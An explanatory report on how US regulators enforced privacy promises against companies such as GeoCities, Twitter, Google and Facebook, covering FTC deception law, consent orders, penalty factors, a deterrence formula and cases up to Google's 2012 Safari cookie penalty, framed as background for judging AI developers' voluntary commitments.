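# Broken privacy promises by large technology companies: how they were punished, and what this implies for AI developers' voluntary commitments

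## How a privacy promise is enforced in law

A privacy promise is a company's public statement about what it will or will not do with its users' information. Technology companies have made such promises since the early days of the commercial internet, mostly without any law requiring them to. US regulators have accused many of these companies, including Google and Facebook, of breaking their promises. The companies often paid nothing, or paid sums that critics considered trivial relative to their income, although some US states have recently won far larger amounts. AI developers now make voluntary promises about user data and the safety of their systems, and the history of privacy promises offers some evidence of how far such commitments can be relied on.

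The United States has no single privacy law that covers every company. *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (Linebaugh, 2019), a briefing for members of Congress, describes separate statutes for children's data, banking and health care, with a more general law filling some of the gaps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that general law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

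Congress added those words in 1938, and the FTC went on to use them against false advertising and dangerous products, among other things. When the agency turned to online privacy in 1995, it worried that regulation would slow the internet's growth, so it let companies write their own rules in their privacy policies and took on the job of enforcing them. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes the agency's role as a backstop to self-regulation. Under this arrangement, the FTC had very little to enforce against a company that made no promises, and most companies were not required to make any.

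### What counts as a promise

The ban on deception covers more than a company's privacy policy. *A Scientific Approach to Tech Accountability* (Choffnes, Hartzog and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the ban as "do not lie" and applies it to marketing and contracts as well.

A company can also make a privacy promise through a settings screen, a public announcement or a help page. Facebook once let users restrict their information to "Only Friends" while the apps those friends had installed could still collect it, and the FTC called the setting deceptive. The agency later took the same view of Facebook's 2014 conference announcement that outside developers would lose access to data about app users' friends. According to the FTC's complaint, which Linebaugh summarises, more than two dozen developers kept that access. Google's 2012 case concerned help-page instructions for users of Apple's Safari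 browser.

The test in each case is the one set out in the *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress in which the FTC (1983) drew together the principles of its earlier cases. To be deceptive, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

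Each of these elements is easier to prove than it may sound. The FTC does not have to show that the claim actually deceived anyone. It looks at the overall impression, so accurate fine print may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline. It presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would be unlikely to advertise something it thought no customer cared about. The FTC also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Its list of deceptive practices includes failure to perform promised services, so a promise that was sincere when the company made it can still become the basis of a case.

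The FTC generally does not act against honestly held opinions or obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. "We care deeply about your privacy" is therefore probably safe, whereas "We do not sell your location data" is a factual claim that can be false. This gives a company that wants to avoid liability some reason to make vague promises, which are hard to break because it is unclear what was promised. Choffnes and colleagues find plenty of vagueness in privacy policies, which tend to list the data a company collects in one place and the uses in another, so a reader cannot tell whether the company uses location history only to make the product work or also for advertising.

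### Why a first violation rarely leads to a fine

If the FTC concludes that a company has broken a clear promise, it can bring a case before an administrative judge. Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, in which they take on binding duties and give up their right to court review without admitting liability. The agency normally takes public comment on the proposed order for thirty days before making it final, according to an overview of its own powers (FTC, 2025). The orders that Google and Facebook accepted in 2011 and 2012 barred further misrepresentation and required each company to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years for two decades.

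Companies have good reasons to settle. They avoid admitting wrongdoing and tend to get milder terms than they would after losing in court, according to the *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017) from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff.

The FTC cannot seek civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government, for a first, stand-alone violation of Section 5. That is why Facebook paid nothing under its 2012 order. A company can be fined straight away for breaking certain rules or statutes, such as the law on children's online privacy, but not for an ordinary broken promise to adults.

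Apart from any fine, a court may sometimes order a company to give up its unjust gains or repay consumers. The FTC used to seek such orders under its general power to ask for injunctions, until the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that this power did not allow them. The ruling may have had only a modest practical effect on privacy cases. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, had already observed that a company facing a Section 5 privacy case almost never pays when users have lost nothing out of pocket.

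If the company then breaks the order, it can face civil penalties, up to a legal maximum for each violation. That maximum was $16,000 in 2012. A catch-up adjustment for inflation later raised it to $40,000, as the trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported, and by 2019 it had reached $42,530. It is now $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It would normally have risen again in January 2026, but the White House budget office cancelled the adjustment because a government shutdown meant there was no October price index, which the formula needs. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) gives this explanation for leaving its own penalties unchanged.

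The FTC cannot impose the penalty itself; only a federal court can. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the agency must first notify the Attorney General, and it may bring the penalty case in its own name only if the Attorney General has not acted within 45 days. Gray writes that the Justice Department rarely turns a case down. The government then has to show that the company more likely than not violated the order, but not that consumers suffered actual harm.

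An order binds only the company that signed it. If a competitor breaks an identical promise the following week, the FTC has to start over with that company. The FTC can, however, seek penalties from a company not bound by the order if it knowingly copies a practice the agency has already condemned in a litigated case, but privacy cases nearly always settle. Solove and Hartzog counted more than 170 privacy settlements from 1997 to early 2014, only one of which produced a civil fine purely for a Section 5 violation that broke an earlier order.

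### How courts set the amount

The leading decision on the size of these penalties is *United States v. Reader's Digest Association, Inc* (1981), a case about junk mail rather than privacy. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided it.

In 1971 the magazine publisher accepted a consent order that barred it from mailing simulated checks and similar items in its sweepstakes. In 1973 it mailed millions of "travel checks" anyway. An FTC lawyer warned the company in April that these violated the order. In May the company told the agency it would stop using them after the end of June, and in the meantime it mailed over four million more. The next year it distributed about two million "cash-convertible bonds". The trial court treated each of the 17,940,521 letters as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $10,000 each. The maximum penalty was therefore about $179 billion, but the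 court imposed $1.75 million, or roughly ten cents a letter.

The Third Circuit upheld both the count and the amount. Five factors had guided the trial court:

1. the good or bad faith of the company
2. the injury to the public
3. the company's ability to pay
4. the desire to eliminate the benefit the company got from the violation
5. the need to vindicate the FTC's authority

Most of the argument on appeal concerned good faith, injury and benefit. The court found bad faith in the company's decision to finish the mailing after a warning and in its failure to ask the FTC for advice beforehand, as the agency's rules allowed. To establish injury, it was enough that people had received material capable of deceiving them. As for benefit, the court noted that the mailings had brought in more than $5 million in gross subscription revenue.

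Three judges of the same court wanted to rehear the case. Judge Adams, writing for them, doubted that Congress had meant to allow penalties of up to $10,000 for each piece of mail, and warned that the same reasoning could lead to millions of dollars in penalties for one newspaper's press run. The majority answered that judges could be trusted to use their discretion. It also cited the Supreme Court's view that Congress wanted to keep companies from regarding these penalties as "nothing more than an acceptable cost of violation".

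Courts' discretion probably explains small FTC fines better than Solove and Hartzog's suggestion, a rule that a fine must reflect the amount of consumer loss. That rule may describe money the agency recovers on behalf of consumers, but the court upheld the penalty in *Reader's Digest* without evidence of any specific loss. The five factors have since become standard, according to Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *In re Facebook, Inc*, a statement by three FTC commissioners, and courts applying their discretion often set penalties far below the maximum.

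### When a penalty deters

Whether a penalty is large enough to discourage a violation depends on more than its size. Economists usually start with a company that cares only about profit. Call its gain from breaking the promise *G*, the penalty *F*, and the probability that it will actually have to pay *p*. The expected penalty is *p* times *F*, and the company has a financial reason to keep its promise only if

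*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a company promises not to use location data for advertising, then uses it anyway and makes $100 million. It expects a 10% chance of being fined. If the fine would be $200 million, twice the gain, the expected penalty is only $20 million, so breaking the promise is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter this company.

By the same arithmetic, taking away the gain is not enough to deter a company. One that gains $100 million and has to hand it back one time in ten still keeps $90 million on average. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner who dissented from the agency's 2019 settlement with Facebook, argued that a penalty should exceed the unjust gains, since otherwise the company breaks even or profits. If the company might escape punishment, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by *p*, the chance of being penalized. Delay raises that threshold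 further. Reader's Digest, for example, had the use of its 1973 revenue for seven years before the trial court set the penalty.

There are reasons to think *p* is low for privacy promises, though nobody can measure it directly because undetected violations leave no record. Choffnes and colleagues stress that outsiders generally cannot read a company's source code or inspect what happens to data on its servers. A gap between promise and practice may therefore stay hidden for years. The FTC also had few people to enforce these promises. It brought about ten privacy complaints a year between 1997 and early 2014, and its privacy division then had around 46 staff. Joel Winston, who had helped run that division, told Solove and Hartzog that the agency had the resources to pursue only "a relatively small fraction of law violators".

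Fines are not the only cost of getting caught, however. Customers may leave, the share price may fall and lawyers' bills will certainly arrive. Call the reputational loss *R* and the legal costs *L*. These need a probability of their own, *q*, because a journalist or researcher can expose a broken promise that never leads to a fine. As a simplification, suppose that exposure always brings both costs. The condition becomes

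*p* × *F* + *q* × (*R* + *L*) > *G*

Suppose our company sees a 30% chance of exposure, which would cost it $150 million in lost business and $20 million in legal fees. That adds $51 million to the expected cost, bringing it to $71 million. This is still less than the $100 million gain, but the fine needed for deterrence falls from $1 billion to about $490 million. Reputation can therefore provide much of the deterrence if customers care and have an alternative.

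How much FTC enforcement changes company behaviour is disputed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2013), introducing Solove and Hartzog's article, asked why enforcement had affected companies so profoundly when the penalties were so small. The article's evidence comes largely from privacy lawyers and former FTC officials, who describe companies and law firms studying each new settlement closely, and companies settling to avoid publicity. This is good evidence that companies pay attention to enforcement, but weaker evidence that they give up very profitable practices, which is the case the formula is about.

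For a first violation, *F* is normally zero, so the result depends on the remaining terms and the burden of the consent order. Part of that burden is small for a giant company. An FTC official predicted in 2011 that one of the new privacy audits would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the $100 million from its location data came in over a year, our invented company would recover that amount in a day or two. The more serious burden is that the next broken promise can bring a fine. That should matter quite a lot to a company that expects to want the same freedom again, provided it believes the FTC will notice.

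### Three ways to call a penalty small

Critics and defenders of a penalty often fail to address each other's arguments because they compare the penalty with different amounts. Common comparisons are with the company's gain from the violation, its total revenue or profit, and the maximum penalty the law allowed.

A penalty can be a tiny share of the legal maximum but a large share of the revenue or profit it is compared with. The *Reader's Digest* penalty was about a thousandth of one percent of the maximum, but as much as a third of the gross revenue from the offending mailings. That revenue also had to cover printing and posting the magazines, so the company may have lost money on the mailings if its profit margin was thin. In 2017 a court ordered the satellite television company Dish Network to pay $168 million for breaking telemarketing rules. Simons and colleagues put this at 12% of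 the company's profits, but only about 0.02% of the maximum, which they put at more than $727 billion.

To illustrate all three, suppose the invented company has annual profits of $20 billion and 50 million users, and a court counts one violation per user. Suppose also that the company was already under an order, so the $53,088 maximum applies.

| Yardstick | Amount | A $200 million fine as a share of it |
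|---|---|---|
| Gain from the violation | $100 million | 200% |
| Annual profit | $20 billion | 1% |
| Legal maximum | about $2.65 trillion | less than 0.01% |

Whether a fine deters depends on how it compares with the company's gain from the violation, adjusted for the chance of escaping punishment. That gain is also the hardest figure to find, because companies rarely publish what a particular practice earned them. Profit and revenue are easy to look up and give some indication of whether a fine will hurt the company, but a fine worth 20% of a year's profit still leaves the company ahead if the violation brought in 40%. The legal maximum is the least informative of the three measures when millions of users are involved, because it depends mostly on how a court counts violations and can reach trillions, which no court would impose.

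The FTC's commissioners disagreed over how to judge the size of Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019. Simons and his colleagues in the majority pointed out that it equalled about 9% of the company's revenue for the previous year and 23% of its profit. Chopra thought the company's unlawful gains had probably been well above $5 billion, which could be true even if the majority's figures were right.

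### Who else can sue

The FTC is only one of several enforcers, and each of them adds its own probability and its own penalty to a company's calculation.

Every US state has a consumer protection statute. Lawyers often call these laws "little FTC Acts" because many borrow the FTC Act's concepts of unfairness and deception. A state attorney general can sue under them without waiting for the FTC. Many of the statutes allow civil penalties for a first violation, so a company with no federal order against it can still face a fine.

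Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, as *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, a chapter in a legal handbook, confirms. They have to rely on state statutes, contract law or privacy torts, often through class actions. Their usual difficulty is proving harm. Choffnes and colleagues note that plaintiffs usually need to show some kind of financial injury, but a person whose data was improperly disclosed has often lost no money.

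European regulators can penalize a company without showing that it broke a promise, because the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, imposes duties on companies whatever their policies promise. The law also lets individuals seek remedies for damage caused by unlawful processing of personal data. For the most serious violations, a regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, even for a first violation.

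## 1998 to 2012: settlements that carried no fine

The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in August 1998, against GeoCities, a site where people built free home pages. Its two million members had joined by filling in a form that asked for contact details and, optionally, their education, income, marital status, occupation and interests. GeoCities told them it would not release the optional details without permission and would use their personal information only to provide the offers and products they had requested.

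According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (1998), GeoCities had sold, rented or disclosed this information to outside companies, which used it for purposes the members had not agreed to. The FTC also objected that GeoCities appeared to run a children's club and some contests itself, when volunteers ran them and kept the personal details that children sent in.

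GeoCities settled without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing, as ClickZ reported in *GeoCities Settles with FTC on Kids' Data Complaint*. It accepted a twenty-year order that barred it from misleading people about how it used their data. The company also had to post a clear privacy notice and get a parent's consent before collecting information from children aged 12 and under. It had to let existing members have their data removed, and ask the companies that had received that data to delete it. Each future violation could cost up to $11,000.

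The settlement fitted the FTC's preference at the time for letting websites regulate themselves. The FTC pointed out that the parental consent term matched the industry's own guidelines. Jodie Bernstein, who ran its consumer protection bureau, praised GeoCities for accepting the new protections and hoped other sites would copy them. Commissioner Orson Swindle voted to make the order final in February 1999 but stressed, in a statement the FTC quoted, that he would not necessarily support imposing the same duties on other sites by law. Congress had passed a law on children's online privacy in late 1998, but for adults the FTC could do little more than hope that other companies would adopt similar protections.

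### Twitter and the dictionary password

In June 2010 the FTC announced a case against Twitter, its first of this kind against a social network. Twitter's privacy policy had promised "administrative, physical, and electronic measures designed to protect your information from unauthorized access". Its help pages told users that "only author and recipient can view direct messages", and that people who protected their accounts could decide who saw their tweets.

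In its complaint, *In the Matter of Twitter, Inc* (2010), the FTC described security that fell well short of this. For three years almost every Twitter employee could reset any user's password, read private tweets and post from any account. Until January 2009 employees logged in to these controls through the same page as the public, and Twitter did not block an account after repeated wrong password guesses.

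That month an intruder ran a program that tried thousands of passwords until it found an employee's, which was a common dictionary word in lower case. This gave the intruder access to every user's private tweets. The intruder also reset some users' passwords and posted them on a website, and other people used them to send fake tweets, including one from Barack Obama's account that offered his followers a chance to win $500 of free gasoline. In April another intruder got into an employee's personal email, found two old passwords in plain text, and guessed the administrative password from them.

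The order became final in March 2011. Twitter had to stop misleading users about security and privacy, set up a security programme and have an outside assessor review it. The Associated Press (2011) reported that "no monetary damages were assessed." Twitter probably gained little from breaking its promise beyond the money and effort it saved on security, so even a penalty several times that gain might have been small.

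### Google Buzz and the Gmail contacts

Google's violation came from the launch of Buzz, a social network it added to Gmail on February 9, 2010. A new social network is of little use to people who have no contacts on it, so Google drew users' initial contacts from the people they already emailed.

Google's privacy policy promised to ask for consent before using sign-up information "in a manner different than the purpose for which it was collected". The FTC argued that people had given Google their information to get email, and that Google broke its promise by using it for social networking without asking.

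On launch day, Gmail users could choose between "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". The FTC alleged that Google enrolled some users in parts of Buzz even though they had clicked "Nah", and that the "Turn Off Buzz" option did not fully remove them. Google also failed to make clear to users who joined that Buzz would by default publish the names of the people they emailed most. Thousands of users, whose contacts included ex-spouses, patients, employers and competitors, complained.

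Google soon changed Buzz to suggest contacts instead of adding them automatically. It also settled a private class action for $8.5 million, according to eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Complaint Settled with FTC*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, put the number of Gmail users in the United States at over 37 million, so the class action cost Google about 23 cents per user. The FTC settlement, announced in March 2011, required no further payment.

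The settlement did add duties, and one went further than Google's original promise. Google now had to get users' express consent before a product change led it to share their information with third parties in ways that contradicted the practices it had stated when it collected the data. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch voted for the settlement but had "substantial reservations" about this term, in a statement printed with the FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011). He wrote that Google had promised to ask for consent but had never said that users would have to opt in. The term would also apply to every Google product for twenty years. Rosch found it so contrary to Google's interests that he wondered why the company had agreed, and whether it hoped the FTC would use the term as leverage against its competitors. As his objection suggests, a settlement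 without a fine can still restrict a company that wants to change its products often.

### Facebook's eight counts

The Facebook case was broader. When the FTC announced the settlement in November 2011, Facebook had more than 750 million users, according to the FTC's *Facebook, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011). The complaint, reprinted in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, contains eight counts, most of which allege that Facebook's software contradicted a specific statement the company had made.

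**Friend lists.** In December 2009 Facebook made several kinds of profile information public, including users' friend lists, profile pictures and the pages they had "liked", even though many users had restricted this information. For example, it overrode the choice of about 586,000 users who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile. In a series of screens, Facebook promised users "more control" and offered to keep their "Old Settings", but it did not adequately explain that some old settings would stop working. The FTC warned that a friend list could reveal someone's sexual orientation or political views to an employer or a government.

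The agency called this change unfair as well as deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness charge mattered because Facebook had applied its new rules to information people had posted under the old ones.

Before using an app for the first time, Facebook users had to click through a box that said it would pull their profile information and "other content that it requires to work". In many cases apps could access much more than they required. A quiz about a television show could access a user's relationship status and the web address of every photo and video the user had uploaded. Apps installed by a user's friends could also access information the user had restricted to "Only Friends". Facebook offered a way to stop this, but the link to it referred to "applications you use",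 so people who used no apps had no reason to click it.

In April 2010, a post on Facebook's blog said the company did not share users' information with advertisers unless users told it to. "Any assertion to the contrary is false. Period." Yet from at least September 2008 until late May 2010, Facebook often sent advertisers the ID numbers of users who clicked on their ads. An advertiser could use the number to open a user's profile, find their real name and link it to the traits the ad had targeted. For example, an ad might have been aimed at 23-year-old men who were interested in men and "liked" a certain prescription drug. The FTC alleged only that advertisers could make these links, and gave no example of one that had.

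Facebook told users that if they deactivated their accounts, their information would be "immediately made inaccessible to other Facebook users", and that deletion was permanent. But each photo and video had its own web address, and Facebook kept showing the file to anyone who had that address, even after the owner had deleted the account.

Another count concerned a "Verified Apps" badge, for which developers paid $375, or $175 if they were students or nonprofits. Facebook described the badge as a sign that users could trust an app, but it had not checked the security of these apps any more than that of others. About 254 apps received the badge, so Facebook collected at most about $95,000 in fees, in a year when its revenue was $777.2 million. Nobody outside the company could make a similar estimate of what it earned by opening up profiles, which was probably far more.

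### The dispute over Facebook's denial

Facebook accepted the order while stating that it "expressly denies the allegations set forth in the complaint". Three commissioners voted to approve the final order in August 2012, and one took no part. Commissioner Rosch dissented, mainly because Facebook had denied the allegations.

The FTC may accept a settlement only if it has reason to believe that the company broke the law and if the settlement is in the public interest. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* (2012) argued that neither condition was met when the company flatly denied the charges. The agency's rules let a company say that its signature was not an admission, but Rosch read them as not allowing it to deny the allegations outright. He preferred the practice of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which refused to settle with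 companies that denied its charges. Companies had to state that they neither admitted nor denied the charges.

The majority replied in the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012) that its reason to believe came from the evidence its staff had gathered, whatever Facebook said. The denial did not make the order harder to enforce, and the majority thought the rules allowed it. The lawyer D. Reed Freeman pointed out in the IAPP's *FTC finalizes FB settlement, reconsiders liability denials* (2012) that such denials were not new. Even so, the majority shared Rosch's worry that the public might think the FTC settled cases without good grounds. It announced that "express denials will be strongly disfavored" and promised to consider changing the rules.

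The majority seems right that the denial did not change Facebook's legal duties. But the denial may have made the settlement less embarrassing, and because Facebook paid no fine, embarrassment was a large part of its immediate punishment.

Rosch also doubted that the order clearly covered misleading statements by apps running on Facebook. A reporter had found that choosing "only me" in a newspaper's app did not hide what a user read from the app's other users. The majority answered that Facebook would be liable if an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's own promises about it, including for the kind of disclosure that concerned Rosch.

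### What the orders added

The three orders had much in common:

| | Twitter | Google | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading users | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Required programme | Information security | Privacy | Privacy |
| Outside assessments | Every 2 years for 10 years | Every 2 years for 20 years | Every 2 years for 20 years |
| Consent before wider sharing | No | Yes | Yes |
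| Payment to the government | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The ban on misleading users repeated what Section 5 already required, but breaking it could now bring a fine.

The FTC's settlement with Google was the first to require a company to run a comprehensive privacy programme. Facebook's order required a similar one. The company had to put someone in charge, identify foreseeable risks to users' information, introduce controls against those risks, test the controls and change any that did not work. Facebook also had to make sure that outsiders could not get information from its servers more than thirty days after a user deleted it, which dealt directly with the photo problem.

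An outside professional then had to certify that the privacy controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. Facebook chose this assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. It had to send the agency the first assessment, but could keep later ones on file unless the FTC asked for them. The company also had to keep for five years any document that cast doubt on its compliance, in case of an investigation.

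### Why the companies paid nothing

When members of the public urged the FTC to fine Facebook, the agency replied in its *Letters to Commenters* (2012) that it had no power to fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The same limit applied to Twitter and Google, so we can't infer from the lack of fines how serious the commissioners thought the violations were.

However, the FTC could have made Facebook pay without fining it. Chris Hoofnagle (2011), of Berkeley's law school, argued in a public comment that the FTC should make Facebook give up the money it had earned by opening up users' profiles. He cited a 2004 case in which, by his account, a company called Gateway had to surrender its gains from selling a customer list it had promised to keep private. He also wanted Facebook to restore users' old settings. Otherwise, he thought, Facebook's promise not to repeat the violation was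 worth little, because it had already opened profiles as far as it could.

The FTC made the order final without changes. Facebook kept the money and the new defaults, whereas GeoCities at least had to let its members remove their data. The limit on civil penalties does not explain this difference. The agency may have been lenient, or it may have doubted that it could prove how much of Facebook's advertising revenue came from the change. Gateway's gain would have been much easier to measure, since it came from selling a list.

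### What officials expected

Officials expected the threat of future penalties to make companies comply with the orders. FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz called the Google agreement "a tough settlement that ensures that Google will honor its commitments". The FTC told a Florida man who wanted Facebook fined that it hoped the prospect of civil penalties, which the company had not faced in 2009, would have "a significant deterrent effect". The three commissioners in the majority wrote that they would monitor Facebook closely and would "not hesitate to seek civil penalties for any violations".

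According to a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Google Buzz settlement would give Google new privacy rules* (2011), the Buzz order bound only Google but helped show the whole industry what the FTC expected.

The FTC put considerable trust in the outside assessments. When another commenter proposed random, unannounced audits of Facebook, the agency replied that the assessments, due every two years, would be an important way to monitor the company, and that it could seek penalties without waiting for the next one. According to EPIC's chronology, *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, EPIC asked for the assessments to be made public as far as possible. The final order did not require this, so users and researchers would have little chance of spotting a weak assessment, a problem that became clear over the following years.

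The first test of the threatened penalties came almost immediately. The lawyer David Munkittrick noted that, one day before announcing Facebook's final order, the FTC announced that Google would pay a penalty for violating the Buzz order.

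## 2010 to 2013: Google's Street View and Safari cases

In 2007 Google began sending camera cars around the world to photograph streets for Street View, a feature of Google Maps. The cars also logged the location of Wi-Fi networks for Google's location services. In May 2010 Google announced that the cars had been recording "payload" data, the content people were sending over unsecured Wi-Fi networks, including emails, passwords and the addresses of web pages. Google had about 600 gigabytes of this data, equivalent to roughly 300 million printed pages, according to *FTC Closes Google Privacy Inquiry*, an article by Consumer Watchdog, a consumer-rights group that later fought Google's Safari settlement.

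Google discovered the payload data only after the data protection authority in Hamburg asked it for information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*, the company first denied collecting the data, then said it had only fragments, and finally admitted to having entire emails and passwords.

### Street View: assurances instead of an order

The FTC (2010) ended its inquiry that October with a two-page letter to Google's lawyer. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote that Google's internal reviews had been inadequate because they had failed to catch the data collection, both before the project started and after it launched. But Google had since appointed a director of privacy for engineering, added privacy training and promised to delete the data. It also assured the FTC that it had not used the data in any product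 and never would. Vladeck called this assurance "critical to mitigate the potential harm to consumers".

Google made its promises after the FTC's inquiry began, and they persuaded the agency to drop it. The inquiry itself was not about a broken promise. Google's promises had less legal force than the Buzz order of the following year. A closing letter does not require an outside assessor, and a company that breaks such promises has not violated an order, so the FTC cannot seek a civil penalty.

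The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, opened an inquiry as the FTC was closing its own. According to the full FCC report, which Google released in April 2012, one engineer had intentionally written the code to collect the data. He wrote it in 2006 as a side project, hoping the data might be useful in other Google products. He told two colleagues, including a senior manager, and gave the whole Street View team a document noting that Google would log the data.

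Managers told the FCC that they had not read this document, although one had approved it before the engineer wrote it. Another engineer checked the code line by line for bugs and said he never noticed what it did. The engineer who wrote the code had considered privacy but reasoned that the cars would not stay near anyone for long. His to-do list included discussing privacy with a company lawyer.

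The findings are hard to reconcile with the word "inadvertent", which Vladeck had repeated in his letter without challenging it. The FTC had also accepted Google's statement that it was "mortified by what happened", according to the Benton Institute's *Google Is Faulted for Impeding US Inquiry on Data Collection*, published when the FCC's findings came out. The findings do not prove that Google's leaders wanted the data, and the company maintained that it had never authorized the collection.

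### The FCC's $25,000 fine

On April 13, 2012, the FCC proposed to fine Google $25,000 for obstructing its investigation. According to the agency's entry for the case, *Google Inc*, the company had "willfully and repeatedly" violated a directive to answer a letter of inquiry. Google paid the FCC nothing for recording people's emails.

The base fine was $12,000, and the maximum was $337,500, or $112,500 for each of three failures: not identifying employees, not producing emails and not providing proper declarations. The FCC wrote that it had chosen $25,000 "to deter future misconduct in view of Google's ability to pay". ProPublica's *Why the FCC Fined Google Just 68 Seconds in Profits*, however, calculated that Google, which had made $2.89 billion in the previous quarter, earned that much every 68 seconds. The maximum fine would have equaled about 15 minutes of profit.

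Google wrote a 17-page letter blaming the FCC for the delays but agreed to pay, according to *Google blasts FCC handling of 'Street View' probe* (2012).

The FCC found "no clear precedent" for applying the relevant section of the Communications Act to the collection itself, as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *FCC Reveals New Twist In Google 'Street View' Case*. The engineer had also invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and the agency still had "significant factual questions" about why Google had collected the data. EPIC's *FCC Investigation of Google Street View* criticizes the FCC for relying on Google's statements about the data instead of examining it. French regulators, by contrast, fined Google €100,000 for the collection, their largest fine up to that point.

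A fine for obstruction should be compared with what the company stood to gain by obstructing. If the missing emails and names could have supported a finding that Google broke the law, $25,000 was a very low price for avoiding one.

In March 2013 Google agreed to pay $7 million to 38 states and the District of Columbia, 280 times the FCC's fine. Connecticut, which led the negotiations, received $520,823. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Google*, the company also had to train its employees, eventually destroy the data and pay for a publicity campaign on Wi-Fi security, including a how-to video and two years of daily online ads for it. In the signed agreement, Google also committed not to use the payload data, and not to collect more from its cars without notice and consent, which the FTC had accepted as an assurance.

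Google probably gained almost nothing from the payload data. The engineer once used it to identify frequently visited websites and asked a colleague on the search team about the results, who told him the information "had no use or value". The $7 million was therefore many times the gain, but Google made that much profit in a little over five hours. Neither comparison is very informative, because a company that commits a violation through carelessness gains mostly the money and time it saved by not checking its software, and nobody has estimated that amount.

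### How Google got past Safari's cookie block

The Safari case is a much clearer example of a broken promise, and it concerned Google's main business, advertising.

A cookie is a small file, often containing just an identification code, that a website saves in a visitor's browser. Google's advertising network, DoubleClick, placed ads on many sites. When a browser loaded a page with one of these ads, it sent DoubleClick the code from its cookie, the page's address and the computer's IP address (its number on the internet). Reback, Yorio and Yang (2012) explain in *Revised Reply Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to the Entry*, a court brief for Consumer Watchdog, that DoubleClick stored this information in a database under the cookie's code. Over time, Google could build a detailed picture of what a person read and searched for, and choose ads to match.

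Apple's Safari browser generally blocked "third-party" cookies, which come from a company other than the one whose site the user is visiting. But if a user submitted a form embedded in the page, for example to give a mailing address, Safari let the form's owner set a cookie. Once Safari had accepted one cookie from a domain, it accepted any others from the same domain.

Google offered a browser plug-in that opted users out of DoubleClick's targeted ads, but made no version for Safari. On a help page, Google told Safari users that they did not need to do anything as long as they kept the browser's default setting, which "effectively accomplishes the same thing as setting the opt-out cookie".

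According to the FTC, Google then used the exception for forms to get around the block. When a Safari user visited a Google site or a site in its ad network, Google's code falsely signaled to the browser that the user was submitting a form. Safari then accepted a temporary DoubleClick cookie, and after that it also accepted the advertising cookie that Google had assured users Safari would block.

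The FTC charged Google with violating two parts of the Buzz order. The first barred the company from misrepresenting how much control people had over their information, which the help page had done. The second barred false claims about following privacy programmes. Google said it complied with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose members had to disclose how they collected data, but it had not told Safari users about these cookies. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga* (2012) singled out this charge as novel. Google had joined the industry code voluntarily, but under the order it could be fined for falsely claiming to follow it.

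### Who noticed

A graduate student revealed what Google was doing, according to the law firm Manatt's *Google to Pay $22.5 Million Fine to FTC Over Privacy Violations*. Reback and colleagues describe the person as a Stanford researcher whom the Wall Street Journal had credited with the discovery. Google acknowledged the practice but called it unintentional. The FTC later said in a Twitter Q&A that it had begun investigating before the press coverage, but did not say when it first learned of the cookies.

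The monitoring required by the Buzz order did not reveal the practice. This is not very surprising, because the order took effect on October 28, 2011, the cookies dated from before February 15, 2012, and outside assessments were due every two years. A researcher could find the problem sooner because cookies leave traces in the user's own browser.

### A penalty of five times the gain

On August 9, 2012, the FTC announced that Google would pay $22.5 million, the largest penalty the agency had ever obtained for a violation of one of its orders. Google also had to disable the cookies and keep a system running until February 2014 to remove them from users' browsers. It denied any violation.

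FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz warned that companies that broke their orders would have to pay "many times what it would have cost to comply". The government later supported this in court by estimating that Google had "earned no more than $4 million from the alleged violation", which would make the penalty at least 5.6 times the gain. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) later used this ratio as a benchmark for Facebook's penalty.

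Leaving aside reputation and legal costs, the condition for deterrence, with *p* as the chance of having to pay, becomes

*p* × $22.5 million > $4 million, so *p* > 0.18

A company that cared only about profit would therefore have been deterred if it saw more than about an 18% chance of having to pay. The chance seems likely to have been higher than that in the Safari case, because the code ran in millions of browsers, where any researcher could study it, and Google was already under an FTC order. It might be lower for a violation hidden on a company's own servers.

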